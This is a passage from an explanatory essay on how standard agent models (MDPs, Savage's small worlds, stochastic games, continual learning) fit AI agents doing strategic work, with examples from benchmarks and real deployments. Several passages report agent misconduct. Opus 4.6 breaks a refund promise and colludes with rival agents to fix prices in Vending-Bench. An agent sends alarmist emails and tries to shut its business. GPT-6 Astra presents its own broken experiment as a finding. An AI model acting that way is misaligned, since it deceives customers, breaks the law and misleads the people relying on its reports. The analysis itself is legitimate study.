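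*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up with newer Claude models and tested what causes the gap. In its sepsis task, a program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Even a program that caught 95% of cases without treating anyone unnecessarily would have cost $1,445 per patient. A lower safety score usually comes with lower costs, so it doesn't simply reflect bad work.

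A team of one manager and eight coders using Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So neither how a model behaved alone nor how its team behaved on another task reliably predicted how the team would behave.

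Describing the sepsis team as a single agent that cares less about safety would fit its average score but wrongly predict how the team works internally. Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to check whether, in each run, any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In the news task the link was much weaker, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

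The attempts to close this gap nearly test what happens when an organisation is rearranged but its goal stays the same. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably work, and neither did having agents review one another's code. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, although not for every model. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for everyone. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams roughly to the level of single agents.

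It mattered a great deal whether one coder or all eight received the responsibility. This should hardly have mattered if the team had been one agent that cared little about safety, so the result is good evidence for an organisational model of these teams. But not every change of structure has such an effect. When Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and connections of 90 consultancies, the gap stayed much the same. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams all used Claude models, so teams of other models may respond differently.

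The results suggest that designers can make a team behave like a single agent by letting one member see and change the whole system. Both teams and single agents are harder to predict when their goal is incomplete. In the sepsis task, nobody told the single agents or the teams how much money a missed case was worth, so they had to decide.

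## What happens when the goal, the score and the options are not fixed?

Deciding how much a missed case of sepsis should count differs from writing a program to a given standard, because nobody has set the standard yet. Strategic work involves many such decisions. Suppose a company tells an agent to make the calendar program a success over the next two years. The agent has to decide whether success means more users, more income or fewer missed appointments. A rival may copy any feature the agent adds, and a phone maker may introduce a kind of alert that no app could send before. If the agent raises the price, it may need a year to learn how many customers left as a result.

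Delayed reward is the easiest of these difficulties for the standard models to represent. In an MDP, a reward can come 500 steps after the action that earned it, as long as the state records anything still on its way, such as goods a shop has ordered. Delay slows learning, but the model still fits. The other difficulties are more serious because a modeller has to write down the states, actions and reward before the agent starts.

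### Small worlds and grand worlds

Leonard Savage encountered this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which sets out one of the standard theories of rational choice. His decision-maker lists the possible states of the world, the acts available to her, and the consequence of each act in each state. If her preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she had assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

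In Savage's example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette and a wasted egg | Five-egg omelette |

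Suppose each egg in the omelette adds 1 to the score, washing the saucer subtracts 0.2, and the egg is rotten with probability 0.1. Breaking the egg into the bowl then scores 5.4 on average, breaking it into the saucer 5.7, and throwing it away 5, so she should use the saucer.

Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. It leaves out nearly everything, including whether one of the guests is allergic to eggs. The grand world includes everything that could matter to the decision-maker. In principle, she could compare every possible plan for her whole life in the grand world and choose one. Savage thought this was absurd, and said people can't even plan a picnic or a game of chess that way. He believed his theory was useful only in fairly small worlds, and he knew of no precise rule for choosing one.

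Chess is hard because the rules determine every legal position but there are far too many to write out. More computation helps with that, and computers now play much better than people. The picnic is hard because nobody has a complete list of possibilities to search. Hutter's AIXI is meant to get around this by covering every environment that a computer program could generate, but its possible actions and its reward are still fixed in advance.

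A consequence in a small world is also usually a gamble in the grand world. The calendar agent might expect a new feature to bring in 1,000 customers and treat that as the final result. But their value depends on how long they stay, how much support they need and what the rival does next.

The bug-fixer starts with a small world already defined by a bug report, some code and a set of tests. In strategic work, someone has to define the small world first. A standard model can describe what an agent does after that, but it doesn't explain why the agent considered some acts and consequences and left out others.

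### Rivals who respond

Savage's table also assumes that the choice of act doesn't affect how likely each state is. Breaking an egg into a saucer doesn't make it rotten, but cutting the price of the calendar program may well make a rival cut its own.

If the rival follows a fixed rule, a modeller can treat it as part of the environment and keep using an MDP. If the rival is also learning and planning, the usual model is a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Like an MDP, which is the one-player case, a stochastic game has states, but in each state all the players choose actions at once. Their combined actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

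For two players with exactly opposed interests, the equation for the value of a state looks almost the same as in an MDP:

V(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ]

Here a and b are the two players' actions. "Val" replaces the "max" in the Bellman equation and means the highest average result the first player can guarantee whatever the other does, when both may choose at random. Shapley proved that these values exist and are unique, so the model predicts a definite result when both players play optimally.

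The interests of two calendar companies are only partly opposed, since a price war hurts both. Suppose each company sets a high or low price every month. Each earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one company charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. At a discount factor of 0.9 per month, a permanent price war is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each company. The price war is stable because a company that raised its price alone would earn nothing that month.

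But each company could also charge the high price until the other charges the low one, and then charge the low price forever. Keeping to this arrangement is worth 30, while undercutting the rival is worth only 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the arrangement is also stable in the same market.

At a discount factor below 0.5, undercutting would be worth more and this arrangement would collapse. Looking further ahead therefore makes an extra outcome stable, so an observer who knows only that both companies are rational can no longer predict whether each will earn 10 or 30. The observer also has to know what each company expects the other to do.

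In a stochastic game, the modeller still has to specify the players, their possible actions and their rewards. A third company that enters the market with a free calendar is in the model only if the modeller thought of it.

### Problems where learning never ends

An agent in a changing market may also have no final solution to find. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of problem with a simple rule: a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. (The big world hypothesis gives a different reason for never stopping, which is that the agent is too small to learn everything.)

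Under one definition, a problem is continual if no optimal agent ever stops learning. To apply this definition, the modeller first chooses a set of history-based policies, called a basis. For a neural network, the basis could contain one policy for every possible setting of its weights. A learning rule then picks a policy from the basis after each new experience, as training does when it adjusts the weights. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always acts like one particular policy in the basis.

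Suppose users of the calendar program prefer either early or late reminders, and their preference flips with probability 0.1 each month. An agent that settles on one setting will be right about half the time in the long run, while one that copies last month's preference will be right 90% of the time. If the basis contains only "always early" and "always late", the better agent keeps switching between them forever, so the problem is continual.

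If the basis also includes "do whatever users preferred last month", the same agent has acted like this member from the beginning, so by the definition it isn't learning. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent, there are infinitely many bases for which it looks like a searcher. Whether an agent is still learning therefore depends partly on the modeller's choice of basis.

The definition handles endless change better than a model that looks for one final policy. But Abel and colleagues still take the actions and observations as given, and assume that a reward function captures all the agent's relevant goals. Their framework covers an agent that keeps learning which reminders users like, but not the decision whether the program should serve its users or its advertisers.

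A fixed set of actions restricts a language-model agent less than it seems to, because the agent's actions are text. The command that sends the phone maker's new alert was always a possible string of characters. It produced an error message until the phone maker added the feature, so the list of actions did not change when the alert became available. But before then, the modeller would have had to assign probabilities to the effects of an alert nobody had thought of.

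A modeller can represent some uncertainty about goals by making the goal part of the hidden state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a person knows the reward function and a machine has to infer it. Suppose the calendar company wants speed with probability 0.6 and privacy with probability 0.4, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing "speed" then has an expected value of 0.6. If asking the company always gets a clear answer but lowers the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the model predicts that the agent will ask. This works well when the company's managers know what they want, but if they haven't decided, there is no hidden goal for the agent to discover.

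### A simulated vending machine

When an agent runs a business, results arrive late, and customers and suppliers respond to what it does. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, emails suppliers, sets prices and sends a second agent to restock a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

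In its shortest run, however, the agent thought its goods had arrived before they had, so it couldn't stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, emailed executives about an imminent "critical business failure" and announced that the business had closed. The simulation has no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued. The agent then sent an emergency message about unauthorised charges.

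A POMDP describes the start of this failure well. Whether the delivery had arrived was part of the hidden state, and the agent had the wrong belief about it. A perfect agent would have waited another day or checked the stock. The mistake is evidence that this agent updated its beliefs badly, not that a POMDP is the wrong model. The agent's attempt to close the business is harder to model, because the agent was acting on its own simplified model of the situation, which included an action that the simulator didn't offer.

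Scores rose quickly after that. In November 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, released a second version that lasts for a simulated year and, like the first, starts with $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, a record at the time. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

Opus 4.6 earned some of its money in ways that few owners would accept. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. When several agents ran competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices, the high-price arrangement from the stochastic game. An agent model that assumes Opus wanted only the highest balance predicts this conduct fairly well, but the conduct is a problem for the owner because the score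 left out honesty and the law.

A fixed score doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of machines. Each restocking visit costs money, and goods in the shared warehouse can't meet demand until they are on a shelf. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple program that followed inventory-control rules. The program's designers had modelled the task as a small world, and that model was good enough. The agents' poor results are therefore only weak evidence that the task is beyond standard agent models. They are better evidence that most of the agents managed stock badly.

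### A shop with real customers

Simulated customers can only do what the simulator allows. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose products, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers over the office chat system.

An employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. Nobody had planned for this, but the agent found a supplier and started selling what it called specialty metal items. The shop lost money. The agent sold many of these items for less than they had cost, and it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent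 announced that it would end the discounts, but it began offering them again within days.

The agent coped quite well with the product that nobody had listed. It failed at comparing a buying price with a selling price, a task that is easy to write as an MDP. So even when an agent runs a real shop in the grand world, most of its mistakes may be small-world ones.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer Claude models and better tools for tracking costs. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting a price to a customer. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less.

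Later, the shop agent and its chief executive were both ready to agree a price months in advance for a large delivery of onions. An employee then told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. Profit would have been a poor guide, because a legal penalty could have come long after the sale. The agents needed to realise that their small world left out this law.

Project Vend was one shop, and many of its customers enjoyed trying to trick the agent running it. The project shows what kinds of surprises a real business produces, but not how often agents handle them well.

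### Research tasks that people grade

Choosing what to study and how to judge the results is strategic work too, and AI companies now want agents to do more of it. Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks to METR's tests in November 2026. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR's researchers grade. In another, a model scores philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. It adds that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Both findings can be true if a design can reach the bar and still not be useful to METR. They suggest fast improvement from a low starting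 point, but a few grades from one organisation's staff aren't enough to draw a trend line like the one for software tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to a human colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% each.

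Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. For example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble designing workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A score based only on whether the model had run the experiment and reported a finding would not have reflected this mistake.

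By November, Epoch had tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's averages can make progress look slower than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that work. If evaluators drop tasks once models master them, the averages will only cover tasks that models haven't yet mastered.

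OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers far more work but grades it less closely. It estimates how often agents finished tasks from OpenAI's researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results, with length measured in estimated human working time:

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
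| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents that succeed at 46% of tasks of one length would succeed at about 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long if their failure rate per hour were constant. The actual figure is 35%, which could be higher simply because researchers choose carefully which long tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may also explain part of the improvement since March.

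Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

These figures provide little evidence about how agents choose goals, because a researcher had already decided what to delegate. OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. Its analysis also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably included much of the work for which success was hard to define.

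Agents may be starting to contribute more to the choice of ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He finds that METR-style estimates of the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal results imply, and 41 times longer than Google's imply. He got the METR-style estimates by converting scores on a general index, and estimates at that success rate depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, so the exact ratios are doubtful. A large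 gap is still plausible, since OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

### Missing practice or a missing part of the model?

One explanation for these weaker results is that developers mostly train models on work that a program can check. Another is that describing an agent in terms of observations, actions and a score leaves out the choice of goals. But a description can make an agent perform badly only indirectly, if developers who think in terms of fixed scores give their agents no practice at choosing goals.

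Some of the evidence favours the training explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of test. WeirdML has automatic scoring and fixed goals, so the choice of goals can't explain the difference. However, Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

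Epoch's graphic-design task supports the same conclusion. An employee set the goal and supplied many examples of the right style, but Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart. The model had trouble recognising good work even when it was given the goal.

Models also fail at some tasks that have a fixed target and automatic tests. In MirrorCode, they have to reproduce existing programs, some of which would take a person weeks to write. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that for 8 of the 25 programs, no model produced a full reproduction, and for 4 of them, no model passed even 99% of the tests. Some of the shortfall in open-ended work may therefore come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than their open-endedness.

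Models do sometimes show good judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate agent wrote the code for all of them, so coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. Each run could last up to 120 hours of clock time. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computation than the best human expert to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

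Agents can therefore choose experiments well over several days when someone else supplies the problem and the score. Both explanations predict this. Sherburn also counts choosing interesting problems as part of research taste, but *TasteVal* doesn't test that.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two kinds of research judgement that are relevant here. One is predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a large one, which researchers can check by running the large one. The other is judging whether the measured gain has any real value. He assumes that AI improves six times more slowly at the second kind, and his model then forecasts that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029. With equal rates, the date moves to June 2027. The slower rate is an assumption, so the forecast can't show that judging value is harder to learn, but it shows how much depends on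 the answer.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying who chooses the goal and how the result is scored. In one version, a manager tells the calendar agent to reduce missed appointments. In another, the agent chooses among ten possible goals. Each version would be run with an immediate automatic score, and again with experts who judge the result months later. If agents do badly mainly when experts judge the result, whoever chose the goal, that would support the training explanation. If they do badly mainly when they have to choose the goal, even when that choice is scored immediately, then choosing goals is a separate weakness.

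Both results measure how well agents perform, so neither would settle whether the agent model is wrong. To test the model, an observer could give an agent many such choices, fit one fixed reward to half of them and use it to predict the rest. If the agent always picks more users over fewer missed appointments, the fixed reward will predict its choices perfectly, though they might be terrible. The predictions will be poor if the agent switches between these aims when nothing relevant has changed, even if the company is happy with every choice.
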